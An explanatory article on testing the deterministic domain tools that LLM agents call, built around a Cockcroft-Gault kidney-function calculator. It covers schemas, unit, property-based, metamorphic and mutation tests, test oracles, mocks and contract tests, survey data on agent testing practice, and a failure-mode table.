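# Testing the Domain Tools That LLM Agents Call, and What That Testing Guarantees

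## What is a domain tool, and how does an LLM agent use one?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. An LLM agent is a larger program built around an LLM. The surrounding code gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model requests, and sends the results back until the model writes a final answer. Many of those actions are calls to other programs. A domain tool is a program of this kind that does one specialised job, such as calculating a drug dose or querying a database of share prices.

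Developers can test a domain tool like any other software. They know what a dose calculator should return for a given patient, and a script can check that it does. The model is harder to test because it may respond differently to the same request, and nobody can list the right response to everything a user might type. So how much a well-tested calculator helps make the agent's answer trustworthy depends on how much of the work the calculator does and how much the model does before and after it.

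### Why agents hand exact work to tools

A strong current model can do short sums unaided, but a calculator is still useful because its results are repeatable. A model produces its answer by sampling one fragment of text after another, and *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that the output can vary even at settings that keep the randomness low. A calculator does the same sum in the same way for every patient, and the call leaves a record that an auditor can use to rerun the calculation. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* lists traceable computation and auditable call logs among the practical benefits of tools. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* recommends that validated tools do exact computation while language models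 route and explain, and it cites an evaluation in which clinical calculators sharply cut agents' wrong answers.

An LLM agent also needs tools to get information that its model could not have learned in training, such as this morning's laboratory result, and to take actions, such as sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works* lists both as good uses for tools, and advises against tools where the model can answer from its training alone, as in summarising or translating a text.

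### A kidney-function calculator

The Cockcroft-Gault formula makes a convenient example of a domain tool, because anyone can check it by hand. It estimates creatinine clearance, the rate at which the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Clinicians use the estimate to adjust doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys, as Unbound Medicine's *Cockcroft-Gault formula* explains. The formula is:

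clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for women

For a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL, the numerator is (140 − 70) × 60 = 4,200 and the denominator is 72 × 1.2 = 86.4. Dividing gives 48.6, and multiplying by the factor of 0.85 for women gives 41.3 mL/min. That factor matters because the results with and without it fall on opposite sides of 45, one of the cutoffs (60, 45 and 30) that MDCalc gives for many medications. Those cutoffs are per 1.73 m² of body surface, an adjustment that Cockcroft-Gault leaves out.

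A calculator can implement the Cockcroft-Gault formula perfectly and still be the wrong tool for dosing, because the formula itself has a serious clinical weakness. It dates from 1973 and rests on data from 249 men. Laboratories have since standardised how they measure creatinine, and the National Kidney Foundation estimates that the original method read 10–20% higher than current ones. Modern measurements therefore produce a higher estimated clearance, which leads to a higher dose. Nobody can recalibrate the formula, because no samples from the original study are available. The foundation offers it for research only and recommends newer equations for dosing.

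### What the model sees of the tool

The model never sees the calculator's code. As Anthropic puts it in describing its own model, Claude receives only the schema that the developer wrote and the result that the developer's code returned. A schema is a machine-readable statement of which arguments a tool accepts and of what type, an argument being a value that the model passes in, such as the patient's weight. Together with a few sentences on what the tool does, the schema makes up the tool description. For the kidney calculator it could look like this:

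```json
{
  "name": "creatinine_clearance",
  "description": "Estimates an adult's creatinine clearance in mL/min with the Cockcroft-Gault formula. Use only if serum creatinine is stable.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "age_years": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 18, "maximum": 120 },
      "sex": { "type": "string", "enum": ["female", "male"] },
      "weight_kg": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
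      "serum_creatinine_mg_dl": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 }
    },
    "required": ["age_years", "sex", "weight_kg", "serum_creatinine_mg_dl"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `enum` line restricts sex to the two values for which the formula has a factor. The lower bound on creatinine excludes zero, which would make the program divide by zero. The condition about stable creatinine comes from a real calculator, MSD Manuals' *Creatinine Clearance Estimate by Cockcroft-Gault Equation*, which also includes a reminder to check that the right unit is selected for weight. A person using the web form sees that reminder next to the input box, but an agent's model has only the description, so the developer has to specify the unit there. Putting `kg` in the argument's name is a simple way to do this.

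For the woman in the example, the tool would return a short text:

```
Estimated creatinine clearance (Cockcroft-Gault): 41.3 mL/min
Inputs: female, 70 years, 60 kg, serum creatinine 1.2 mg/dL
```

### The seven steps of a call

Suppose a clinician uses an agent that has this tool among others.

1. The clinician types a request: "Mrs K is 70, weighs 60 kilos, creatinine 1.2. What's her clearance?" The agent's code sends the sentence to the model. The tool descriptions go along with it, and Anthropic's *Define tools* shows them sitting in the system prompt, the block of instructions ahead of the conversation.
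2. The model chooses a tool. It could also answer from general knowledge or ask a question first, and Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* treats all three as things an agent might do with one and the same request.
3. The model fills in the arguments. It writes a structured request with the tool's name and four values. Two of these took some interpretation: the clinician never stated the patient's sex, and gave no unit for creatinine.
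4. Code checks the inputs. If the weight is missing or the age is 150 (for which the formula yields a negative clearance), the call stops here and an error message goes back to the model, which can correct the call and try again.
5. The calculator runs and produces 41.319 and some further decimals.
6. The formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text the model reads, rounds the number, adds the unit and repeats the inputs.
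7. The model reads that text and writes the answer for the clinician. If it needs more information it requests another call instead, and the process returns to step 2.

The model chooses the tool and fills in its arguments. Ordinary code then handles checking, execution and formatting, and the model writes the answer. The calculator's own code therefore runs between steps that depend on the model.

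Developers can shift part of this boundary by moving some of the model's work into software that they can test. Strict mode limits the model to text that fits the schema while it generates the call. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, the model might supply "two" or "2" as text, but with it the value is always the number 2. Developers can also take some decisions away from the model altogether. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a setting that forces the model to call one particular tool, and recommends that the model not fill in arguments the application already knows. For example, code in a hospital's agent could read age, sex and creatinine from the patient's record, so that the model only has to identify the patient.

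Values that fit the schema can still be wrong. Mrs K weighs 132 pounds, which is about 60 kilograms, but the schema for `weight_kg` accepts both 132 and 60. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that output which fits a schema can still contain mistakes, and that the model may invent values if the input is unrelated to the schema.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes the same dependence formally. A tool's output is tolerably close to the ideal output if the input and context are close enough to their ideal versions and the tool is close enough to a correct tool. The context is everything else the call relies on, such as the task's details and the tool's documentation. Testing the calculator addresses only the condition on the tool itself. The paper adds that most errors with deterministic tools come from the inputs. A malformed input typically triggers an error message, but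 a well-formed input with the wrong content can go unnoticed and spoil the steps that follow. The three conditions cover only what happens up to the tool's output, so errors can also arise at step 7.

### Servers and sequences of calls

In the simplest arrangement, an agent's developer also writes its tools. Agents can also use tools on someone else's server, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for finding and calling them. In the version described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's software sends one type of message to list the available tools and another to call one. The standard requires servers to validate all tool inputs and defines a result flag, `isError`, that marks a failed call. It specifies the format of these messages, but whoever writes a tool is responsible for making it correct, for example by using the right formula in a kidney calculator.

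Real tasks often need several tools. An agent might fetch Mrs K's latest creatinine from the laboratory database, pass it to the calculator, and then look up the dose for a clearance of 41.3. Orchestration means choosing which tools to call and in what order, and passing results from one to the next. The model usually does this, but developers can write fixed sequences in code instead. OpenAI, for example, advises developers to merge functions that an agent always calls one after another.

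### How far "deterministic" goes

A program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the starting state are the same. The kidney calculator has effectively no state, so its four arguments determine the result. The output of many other domain tools also depends on state that can change. Anthropic illustrates determinism with a function that fetches the weather in New York City in exactly the same manner each time, but the function's output changes with the weather. Likewise, the same query to a laboratory database can return a different answer after a technician enters a new result.

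A rule that looks fixed can also depend on state. The Model Context Protocol specification includes a sample error message that rejects a departure date for not being in the future and gives the current date. The same argument would have passed a few weeks earlier. The specification also describes tools that keep state between calls, such as a shopping basket that one call creates and later calls fill. The server returns an identifier for the basket, which the model must pass in later calls, and a call that worked yesterday can fail today because the basket has expired.

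Testers can hold the state fixed by using a frozen copy of the database or setting the clock to a chosen date. They can also use a mock, a stand-in for a real service or model that returns prepared responses. A mock laboratory database that always returns a creatinine of 1.2 for Mrs K makes every run comparable, but the test then shows only how the tool behaves with that response, not what the live database will return.

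Determinism also does not guarantee correctness. A calculator whose author typed 0.58 instead of 0.85 would return the same wrong clearance every time. Determinism does mean that one test run establishes what the program does with a given input, and that a developer who sees a failure can reproduce it.

### Testing a component and evaluating an agent

A unit test automatically checks one small piece of software on its own, against a stated expectation. A unit test for the calculator enters Mrs K's four values and checks that the calculator returns 41.3, without using a model. This test covers step 5 of the path, and similar tests can cover steps 4 and 6.

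An end-to-end evaluation runs the whole agent on tasks and scores the final outcome. Here the input is the clinician's sentence, and the evaluator checks the answer the clinician would read. Anthropic recommends pairing each task with an outcome that a program or another model can verify, and cautions against checks so strict that they reject a correct answer over its punctuation. Because the model's behaviour varies, the result is a success rate over many runs. A low rate does not show which step failed. The agent may have skipped the calculator, passed it the wrong weight or misreported its output. A unit test locates a fault precisely, but the test's author supplied the arguments, so it cannot show whether the model would have supplied them.

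Hasan and colleagues distinguish evaluation from testing in similar terms. Evaluation assesses an agent's behaviour and performance, while testing verifies that the system does what its developers intended and continues to do so as the code changes. They collected the test code of 39 open-source frameworks for building agents and 439 applications, and sorted samples of it by the part of the agent under test. The category that contains tools accounted for 29.7% of tests in the frameworks and 40.1% in the applications. Less than 5% of tests covered the part of the agent in which the model plans, and about 1% covered prompts, the instructions that the model reads. Developers put most of their effort into the parts where a test can clearly pass or fail. Hasan and colleagues consider that rational but incomplete. They single out the lack of prompt tests as dangerous, because an update to the underlying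 model can change how an agent responds to the same instructions without causing an error.

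## How are the tools unit-tested?

A unit test sets up the inputs, runs the code and compares the result with a stated expectation. Programmers call these steps arrange, act and assert. For the kidney calculator, the first two steps take one line each. The harder part is choosing which patient data to test and knowing what the calculator should return for each patient.

### A test suite for the kidney calculator

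The first test is usually a patient with a known answer. Mrs K would do, since anyone can work out her 41.3 mL/min on paper. A published case is better, because a developer who misread the formula while writing the calculator may well misread it again while checking by hand. *How to calculate Cockcroft-Gault CrCl using the MDCalc application*, from the Irish health service (HSE), describes two 40-year-old men who each weigh 80 kg and have a creatinine of 100 µmol/L, one 180 cm tall and the other 160 cm. (Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and 88.4 µmol/L equals 1 mg/dL.) By hand, (140 − 40) × 80 ÷ (72 × 100 ÷ 88.4) comes to 98.2 mL/min for both men, because the formula does not use height.

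Real calculators can give these two men different results. MDCalc uses ideal body weight for a patient of normal weight and an adjusted weight for an overweight patient, such as the shorter man, while MSD Manuals specifies an estimate of lean body weight. The example schema has a `weight_kg` field but doesn't specify which weight to use. Whoever writes this test has to decide that first and should then add it to the tool description, since the model has no other source for this information.

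In Python, a reference case and a test of the age limits could look like this:

```python
def test_reference_case():
    result = clearance(age=70, sex="female", weight_kg=60, creatinine=1.2)
    assert result == pytest.approx(41.319, rel=0.005)

@pytest.mark.parametrize("age", [17, 121, 140, 150])
def test_rejects_age_outside_limits(age):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        clearance(age=age, sex="female", weight_kg=60, creatinine=1.2)
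```

The first test accepts any result within half a percent of 41.319. The second runs once for each age in the list and passes only if the calculator rejects all four. Ages 17 and 121 lie just outside the permitted range, and a companion test should confirm that 18 and 120 are accepted, because programmers easily write "less than" when they mean "less than or equal to". At 140 the formula gives exactly zero, which looks like total kidney failure, and at 150 it gives −5.9. Those results are conspicuous, but other wrong ages can produce believable ones. If a record system stores an unknown birth date as 1 January 1900, the patient's age in 2026 is 126, and the formula returns 8.3 mL/min for someone with Mrs K's other values, which is believable for a very sick person. Only the age limit of 120 prevents the calculator from returning that result.

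Boundary errors occur in working medical software. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, audited the 55 clinical calculators behind MedCalc-Bench and fixed over 20 errors. The benchmark is widely used to measure how well language models do medical calculations. One error was in CURB-65, a pneumonia score that gives a point for blood urea nitrogen above 20 mg/dL. The code gave the point above 19, so a patient at exactly 20 scored one point too many, an error that tests at 10 and 40 would have missed.

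Separate tests should cover missing and malformed inputs, such as no weight, a weight of zero, the word "sixty", or an argument that the tool does not have. They should check that the tool returns an error message naming the faulty argument, and that it does not silently fill in or correct the value. If the calculator assumed 70 kg whenever the weight was missing, Mrs K's result would be 48.2, on the wrong side of the cutoff at 45. A subtler case is "not a number", a special value that Python uses for undefined results. Any less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false, even with "or equal to", so a check that rejects weights less than or equal to zero lets it through.

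Rounding gets too little attention. A 70-year-old woman who weighs 59.85 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL has a clearance of 44.96, which the formatter prints as 45.0. If the dosing rule starts below 45, the printed number leads to the wrong dose. Rounding too early causes larger errors. A converter that turns 100 µmol/L into 1.1 mg/dL instead of 1.131 raises the Irish patients' result from 98.2 to 101.0. Krohn-Grimberghe found similar intermediate rounding in a calculator for steroid doses.

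Published versions of the formula also contain rounded constants, so the reference test needs a tolerance. For creatinine in µmol/L, the exact multiplier for women is 88.4 ÷ 72 × 0.85, or 1.0436. Local guidance in England, Nottinghamshire APC's *Renal function calculation and drug dosing/monitoring* (2021), uses 1.04. The doctors' reference site GPnotebook uses 1.23 and then multiplies by 0.85, which makes 1.0455. The two versions give Mrs K 41.2 and 41.4 respectively, and a tolerance of 0.5% accepts both. MedCalc-Bench allows 5% either way for calculators of this type. A calculator that subtracts age from 141 instead of 140 gives Mrs K 41.9, which passes at that tolerance.

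### Rules that hold for every patient

Each of these tests covers patients whom the developer thought of. A property-based test instead states a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a program makes up the inputs. For the kidney calculator one such rule is that doubling the creatinine halves the clearance:

```python
@given(age=st.integers(18, 120), sex=st.sampled_from(["female", "male"]),
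       weight=st.floats(30, 200), creatinine=st.floats(0.3, 10))
def test_doubling_creatinine_halves_clearance(age, sex, weight, creatinine):
    once = clearance(age, sex, weight, creatinine)
    twice = clearance(age, sex, weight, 2 * creatinine)
    assert twice == pytest.approx(once / 2)
```

The code uses Hypothesis, a Python library that generates hundreds or thousands of such patients to find one who breaks the rule. It then shrinks the failing case, which *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) explains as searching for the simplest sample that causes the same failure. For example, a failure first found in a 73-year-old weighing 81.37 kg might shrink to an 18-year-old with round numbers, so the developer can quickly see which input matters.

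These tests don't require knowing the correct clearance for any of these patients, but they do require finding rules that the calculator should follow, and a rule can be wrong. For example, doubling the weight doubles the clearance in the formula, but not always in a calculator that switches to adjusted weight for heavier patients. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) had an LLM agent write tests of this kind for Python packages and instructed it to watch for mathematical properties that it had assumed but that the code was never claimed to have.

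Metamorphic testing compares the results of two runs whose inputs are related in a known way. The doubling test already does this. Another test, for a calculator that accepts both units, checks that the same patient gets the same result with 1.2 mg/dL and with 106.08 µmol/L. If the code multiplies by 88.4 where it should divide, the second run prints 0.0. Krohn-Grimberghe found this type of bug in the calculator for HOMA-IR, an index of insulin resistance.

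Metamorphic testing is most useful where nobody knows the right answer. In *LABFACTORY*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build software for scientific tasks, including a tool that estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. The tool's self-checks rotate and shift the structure, reorder the atoms and rename the protein's chains. None of this changes the physics, so the estimate should not change. Agent developers seem to rarely use metamorphic testing. Hasan and colleagues list it as "not adopted" and explain that it is hard to define how an agent's open-ended output should respond to a change in input. That reason does not apply to domain tools such as calculators and physics solvers, where the expected response is easy to define.

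Rules about how results relate to each other can all hold even when the results are wrong. If the calculator's code has 0.58 instead of 0.85 as the factor for women, doubling the creatinine still halves the clearance and the results in the two units still agree, but all the women's results are wrong by the same proportion. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes the same problem in an air traffic control simulator. An aircraft that should have circled a given point flew a correctly shaped circuit 8.5 nautical miles away from it. The property tests passed throughout because they checked the order of the circuit's legs but not its position. The kidney calculator therefore needs at least one reference case for each sex to check the values themselves.

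### Where the right answer comes from

A test oracle is the source of the correct answer. For a short formula, hand calculation is enough. For statistical software, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes datasets with certified results, so a developer can run a regression and compare the coefficients digit by digit. The third common oracle is another program that does the same job.

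A second program to compare against is often hard to find. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for online versions of 50 clinical calculators, drawn at random from a collection based on medical abstracts, and found none for 96% of them. Where a second program exists, it may follow a different specification. Nottinghamshire's general practices use two record systems, each with a built-in Cockcroft-Gault calculator, and Nottinghamshire APC warns that the two calculators adjust weight differently. Their results can therefore disagree even if neither has a bug.

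A tool and its oracle can also agree when both are wrong. MedCalc-Bench used its 55 calculators as the oracle for scoring language models. In the calculator for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for chronic diseases, the programmer had misspelled a key as `liver_diease`, so the program added no points for liver disease and gave no error message. For patients with liver disease, a correct tool would fail a test against that oracle, while a tool copied from the benchmark's code would pass. Two programmers who work independently from the same misprinted table will also agree on wrong answers, so the oracle needs to be based on a different source from the tool.

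Some of the corrections in Krohn-Grimberghe's audit replace an older version of a score with a newer one, such as MELD-Na with MELD 3.0 for liver disease. The old code may have been correct when its author wrote it. A test suite for a clinical tool should therefore record which edition of the formula it enforces, so that developers can tell whether a mismatch is a bug or a difference in edition.

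A tool and its test oracle share a mistake most completely when the test takes its expected value from the tool. Suppose the calculator's author swapped two digits and typed 84.8 for 88.4. (The benchmark's Child-Pugh calculator had the same kind of error, giving bilirubin's molecular weight as 548.66 instead of 584.66.) A test that contains its own 88.4 converts Mrs K's creatinine to 106.08 µmol/L, gets back 39.6 instead of 41.3, and fails. If the test instead imports the constant from the tool, both the test's conversion and the tool's conversion back use 84.8, so the errors cancel and the test passes with 41.3.

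Canedo calls such an oracle state-anchored. A specification-anchored oracle instead takes its expected value from constants or published procedures outside the code under test. One state-anchored test in the simulator checked that the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped path that a waiting aircraft flies, was within 6% of the correct value. When a deliberate error lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, the pattern shrank by 24%, but the test still passed because it calculated the "correct" width with the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed.

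### Testing the tests

Canedo found this by mutation testing, which deliberately introduces small faults into a program and counts how many the tests detect. Each faulty copy is called a mutant. According to *Teralizer* (2025), the method assumes that real faults are mostly small deviations from a correct program, and that tests that detect simple faults also detect more complicated ones. In its example, a function returns the absolute value of a number by checking whether the number is at least zero. A mutant checks whether the number equals zero instead, so it turns 5 into −5. A test that tries only zero still passes.

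Many teams instead measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. This is a weak measure. In the kidney calculator, test cases for one man and one woman run every line of the formula, so a test that only checks that both results are positive reaches full coverage but misses the 0.58. As *Etna* (2026) notes, higher coverage does not always lead to finding more bugs. Low coverage is still informative, since no test can detect a fault in a line that never runs.

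Here are five mutants of the kidney calculator, set against four of the tests above, with the reference case and the pair of units both using Mrs K:

| Fault | Reference case | Doubling creatinine | Same patient, two units | Ages outside limits refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 instead of 0.85 for women | detected (28.2) | missed | missed | missed |
| 141 instead of 140 | detected (41.9) | missed | missed | missed |
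| µmol/L multiplied by 88.4 | missed | missed | detected | missed |
| Creatinine rounded to one decimal first | missed | detected | missed | missed |
| Age 121 accepted | missed | missed | missed | detected |

Every test in the table detects a fault that the other three miss. The reference case misses the rounding fault only because Mrs K's creatinine happens to have one decimal. A suite can also contain a test that detects no faults, and its author cannot tell while every test passes.

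Canedo measured 12 suites of property-based tests on 366 mutants. They detected only 3 mutants that the older, hand-written tests had missed, while the hand-written tests alone detected 64. In one module, much of the trouble came from basing the holding-pattern test on the simulator's own values. After Canedo based it on published procedure instead, the test detected 8 more of the module's 46 mutants, with no change to the simulator. These results come from one system, whose developer wrote both sets of tests.

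*An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) provides broader evidence. According to Canedo's summary, tests across 40 projects detected 1,610 mutants. Unit tests detected 1,365 and property-based tests detected 467. Only about one in seven was detected by both, which is the best argument for writing both kinds of test. Projects tend to have far fewer property-based tests, but each was roughly 50 times as effective as a unit test. Property-based tests also take little compute to run. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutants these tests detected turned up within the first 20 generated inputs.

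A perfect mutation score is not a sensible target, because some mutants behave exactly like the original and no test can detect them. An example is a mutant that multiplies weight by age factor instead of age factor by weight.

### Tools that depend on other services

The kidney calculator needs only its arguments. A tool that fetches Mrs K's latest creatinine needs a laboratory database, which may be slow or down and holds real patients' data, so developers test such a tool with mocks. A mock can also reproduce on demand behavior that is rare in a live service. In a test described by Hasan and colleagues, a data source fails on the first call and responds on the second, which shows whether the program recovers. A mock also records how the tool called it, so a test can check that the tool requested Mrs K's record rather than another patient's. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier research which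 found that other kinds of assertion missed half of the defects detected by such checks.

A mock behaves the way its author believes the service behaves, and the author can be wrong. Suppose the laboratory database returns results 50 at a time, oldest first, with a marker showing when there is another page. A developer who does not know this, or forgets it, writes a mock that returns Mrs K's three results all at once. The tool picks the last one and every test passes. In the hospital, Mrs K has 80 results. The tool reads only the first 50 and reports the last of those, a two-year-old value of 0.8, as her latest creatinine. From that value the calculator correctly computes a clearance of 62.0, but her actual latest result would give 41.3. Nothing signals an error, and the two clearances are on opposite sides of two dosing cutoffs.

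Recorded responses help with part of this. The developer captures a real reply from the service once, removes the patient's identity, and replays it in the tests. The recording has the service's real format, but it includes the page marker only if the patient had more than 50 results. It also doesn't reflect later changes, so if the laboratory switches from mg/dL to µmol/L, the recording will still return mg/dL.

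A contract test checks whether the mock still matches the service. It sends a few requests to the live service, or to a test copy that its owner maintains, and checks the behaviour that the tool relies on: every result has a value, a unit and a time; a patient with 80 results gets a first page of 50 and a marker; and an unknown patient number produces an error instead of an empty list. It has to run on a schedule, because the service can change even when the tool's code doesn't. Running the same checks against the mock takes little effort and would have exposed the paging fault immediately. Contract tests are especially important for agents that use other people's MCP servers. In an invented but realistic example from Hasan and colleagues, a home assistant fails to answer a question about the electricity bill, and the developer cannot tell whether the model never called the tool or the server's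 owner changed its schema.

How much to mock is a matter of judgement. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* that developers learn little from a test of how components work together if all the components are mocks.

### Testing calculators that a model wrote

Language models now write many tools, and AgentMD is the largest medical example among the systems discussed here. Jin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to screen about 340,000 abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, for new risk scores. GPT-4 then drafted 24,190 calculators and checked its own drafts against six criteria, such as whether the calculator defined its parameters exactly as the article did. After these checks, 2,164 calculators remained.

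The researchers tested the 50 calculators whose articles had the most citations and 50 others chosen at random. GPT-4 made up five sets of inputs for each. A person worked out the expected results from an online version of the calculator, or from the abstract if there was no online version. The calculators' results matched the expected ones in 91.6% of the 500 cases. The researchers also wrote 100 harder cases by hand for ten of the calculators, many with patients close to a decision boundary, and the calculators passed 84.0% of them.

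The two figures are not strictly comparable, since they cover different sets of calculators, but the drop is what one would expect from boundary cases. It also suggests that a model asked to invent test inputs tends to pick easy ones. For the 91.6%, some expected values came from the same abstract as the tool, so a detail that the abstract omitted or misprinted could make both wrong. The figure also doesn't test the calculators alone, because the agent wrote and ran the code that applied each one. A current model would very probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but one failure in twelve is far too many for a clinical tool, and the 42 failures were useful only because somebody had worked out the right answers independently.

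The unit tests supplied every value a calculator needed. When Jin and colleagues applied the agent to real emergency-department notes, it performed worst on two calculators for which it had made wrong assumptions about values missing from the notes.

LabFactory, the system that built the binding tool, tests for these two problems separately. For a clinical calculation task, it built 55 calculators, each with its own schema and executable rules. Wu and colleagues report that one set of checks passes reference parameters directly to each calculator. If the result is wrong, the fault is in the calculator or the reference, because no model handles the inputs. Separate end-to-end checks start from a patient's note and vary the phrasing of the question, the order of the fields and the spelling of units. If an end-to-end check fails but the direct check passes, this suggests that the model misread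 the note. Most of the fixes from the error analysis concerned reading, such as how to treat a note that says a patient does not have a condition.

On 1,100 held-out notes, another language model judged 94.5% of the finished system's answers correct, and 87.6% matched the reference word for word. Wu and colleagues give no pass rate for the calculators alone, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors came from the calculators and how many from the model. They also report only the build attempts that beat a preset score, so the result shows that an agent can build such a system but not how often it would succeed.

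### What developers test in practice

AgentMD and LabFactory are research projects, so the main evidence about ordinary practice is the survey by Hasan and colleagues, which found that developers concentrate their tests on tools and other predictable code. The reliability of its figures depends on how the researchers obtained them.

They searched GitHub in June 2025 for Python agent frameworks with at least 1,000 stars, two contributors and one test file, which left 39. They then looked for projects that imported one of these frameworks, and cut 7,397 down to 439 applications by dropping copies, short-lived projects and projects with almost no tests. The frameworks contained 15,964 test functions and the applications 110,891. They randomly sampled 377 framework tests and 382 application tests, in proportion to each project's number of tests, and sorted them by hand into ten patterns. One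 test can show several patterns, so the columns total more than 100%.

| Pattern | What the test does | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | Checks a result against a fixed expectation | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Parameterized | Repeats one test over a list of inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative | Checks that bad input produces an error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Test double | Replaces a dependency with a mock or similar | 23.9% | 20.5% |
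| Membership | Checks that the output contains a given item | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Mock assertion | Checks which calls the code made to a mock | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Snapshot | Compares the output with a saved earlier one | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Value range | Checks that a number lies within bounds | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Hyperparameter control | Turns down the model's randomness | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepEval | Has a second model score the output | 0.0% | 1.1% |

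Eight of the ten patterns are familiar from older software. For instance, the test of age limits above is both parameterized and negative. Only the last two patterns exist because of language models, and hardly anyone uses them. Snapshot tests always have the anchoring problem, because their expected value is whatever the program returned last time. They can catch changes in the output but not mistakes that were there from the start.

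The 40.1% share of testing effort given earlier for tools in applications comes from the paper's introduction, while its results section counts 149 of 382, or 39%. The category is also wider than domain tools. Besides calculators and MCP connections, it includes databases, text parsers and the code that splits text into fragments for the model. The abstract puts tools and workflows together at over 70% of testing effort, which cannot be right for frameworks, where the four largest categories combined reach 65% and include logs, outputs, timeouts and guardrails. In applications, the same four reach 75.6%. Ten projects contain about 70% of the applications' tests, so the figures for applications mostly describe those ten.

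None of this changes the main finding, because no plausible correction would raise the share for prompts from about 1% to anything close to the share for tools.

There is a good case for unit-testing tools more than models. Unit tests work where a developer can control the input and observe a definite result, as with a calculator but not a model. A unit test runs in milliseconds and costs nothing, whereas having a strong model judge the output cost close to $79 per 1,000 evaluations in a 2025 benchmark that Hasan and colleagues cite, and the judge has biases of its own. A developer can also fix a bug in a calculator the same day, but cannot repair a model that another company runs. The count may also understate how much attention models get. It covers only test functions in files whose names begin with `test_`, so it would miss a large end-to-end evaluation that a team runs every week from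 a separate script.

However, Sun and colleagues observed that most errors with deterministic tools come from the inputs, which the model supplies. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the danger with their imaginary home assistant, which turns on the lights when a user says "It's too dark to read". After an unannounced update to the model, it sometimes asks instead whether the user would like a lamp on. The tool that controls the lights is as correct as before and still passes all its tests.

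Test counts are a poor guide to how well a team has spread its effort, because a calculator with several limits and units needs dozens of small tests, while a prompt may need only a few well-chosen requests, repeated often. So the large share of tests for tools is not a fault in itself. The 1% for prompts is harder to defend, because it amounts to about four tests in each sample and there is an inexpensive way to write more.

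Kohl and colleagues, at BMW and Amazon Web Services, call it structural testing. The agent's software keeps a trace, which records every model call and tool call made for a request, and the test checks the trace instead of the wording of the answer. In one of their tests, a driver gives a new phone number and asks the agent to update his data. The test passes if the agent called the update tool with the right customer number and phone number. The same test works in other languages once someone translates the request. For the kidney calculator, the test would send the clinician's sentence about Mrs K and check that the call contained a weight of 60 and a creatinine of 1.2.

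The same framework can replace the model with a mock. In a second test, prepared responses carry a conversation through a greeting and a vehicle diagnosis, and the real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres. Testing with the mock is repeatable and checks only the code around the model, but results with the real model can vary between runs, so one pass is weaker evidence than it is for a calculator. Kohl and colleagues arrange their tests as a pyramid, with many quick unit tests of tools and other components at the bottom, fewer tests of how the parts interact in the middle, and a small number of tests of the whole agent at the top. The tests at the top run only if everything below has passed. They report faster diagnosis of failures, based on their own developers' experience. They did not compare projects with and without structural tests, and they say measuring the benefit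 would take a large study.

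## How are a tool's failure modes mapped?

A test suite detects only the kinds of fault that its author thought of. Safety engineers have systematic methods for identifying possible faults, and researchers have begun to apply two of them to LLM agents and their tools. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start from the parts of a system and work out how each could fail. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from the harm they want to avoid and work out how the parts could together cause it, even if none of them fails.

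### A failure table for the kidney calculator

A failure mode is one way a tool or its use can go wrong. IEC's international standard, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), describes a systematic method for identifying failure modes and their effects, both on the item being analysed and more widely. The analyst goes through the item's functions one at a time, asks what happens if the output of each is missing, wrong or late, and records each answer in a row of a table. The kidney calculator's functions are to check its arguments, compute a clearance and return it as readable text.

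Here are six rows for Mrs K, whose correct clearance is 41.3 mL/min:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect on the user | How anyone would notice | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds | Clinician wrote "132" without a unit | Reads 90.9, may prescribe a full dose | By comparing the weight with her record | L2 | Take the weight from the record |
| Stale creatinine | Tool read an old laboratory result | Reads 62.0, may prescribe too much | Only if the output includes the sample date | L2 | Require the date, refuse old samples |
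| Patient outside the formula's valid population | Her creatinine is rising fast, and the formula assumes a stable level | Reads a clearance that is too high | By comparing her last few results | L2 | Fetch several results, refuse if they differ too much |
| Timeout | Overloaded server | Waits, gets no clearance | Error message | L4 | Retry once, then tell the clinician |
| Changed output field | New release renamed the field that the formatter reads | Gets a blank where the number should be, for every patient | Contract test, or a puzzled reader | L1 | Return an error if the field is missing |
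| Missing weight | Clinician left it out | Has to supply it | Error message naming the argument | L4 | Ask for the weight |

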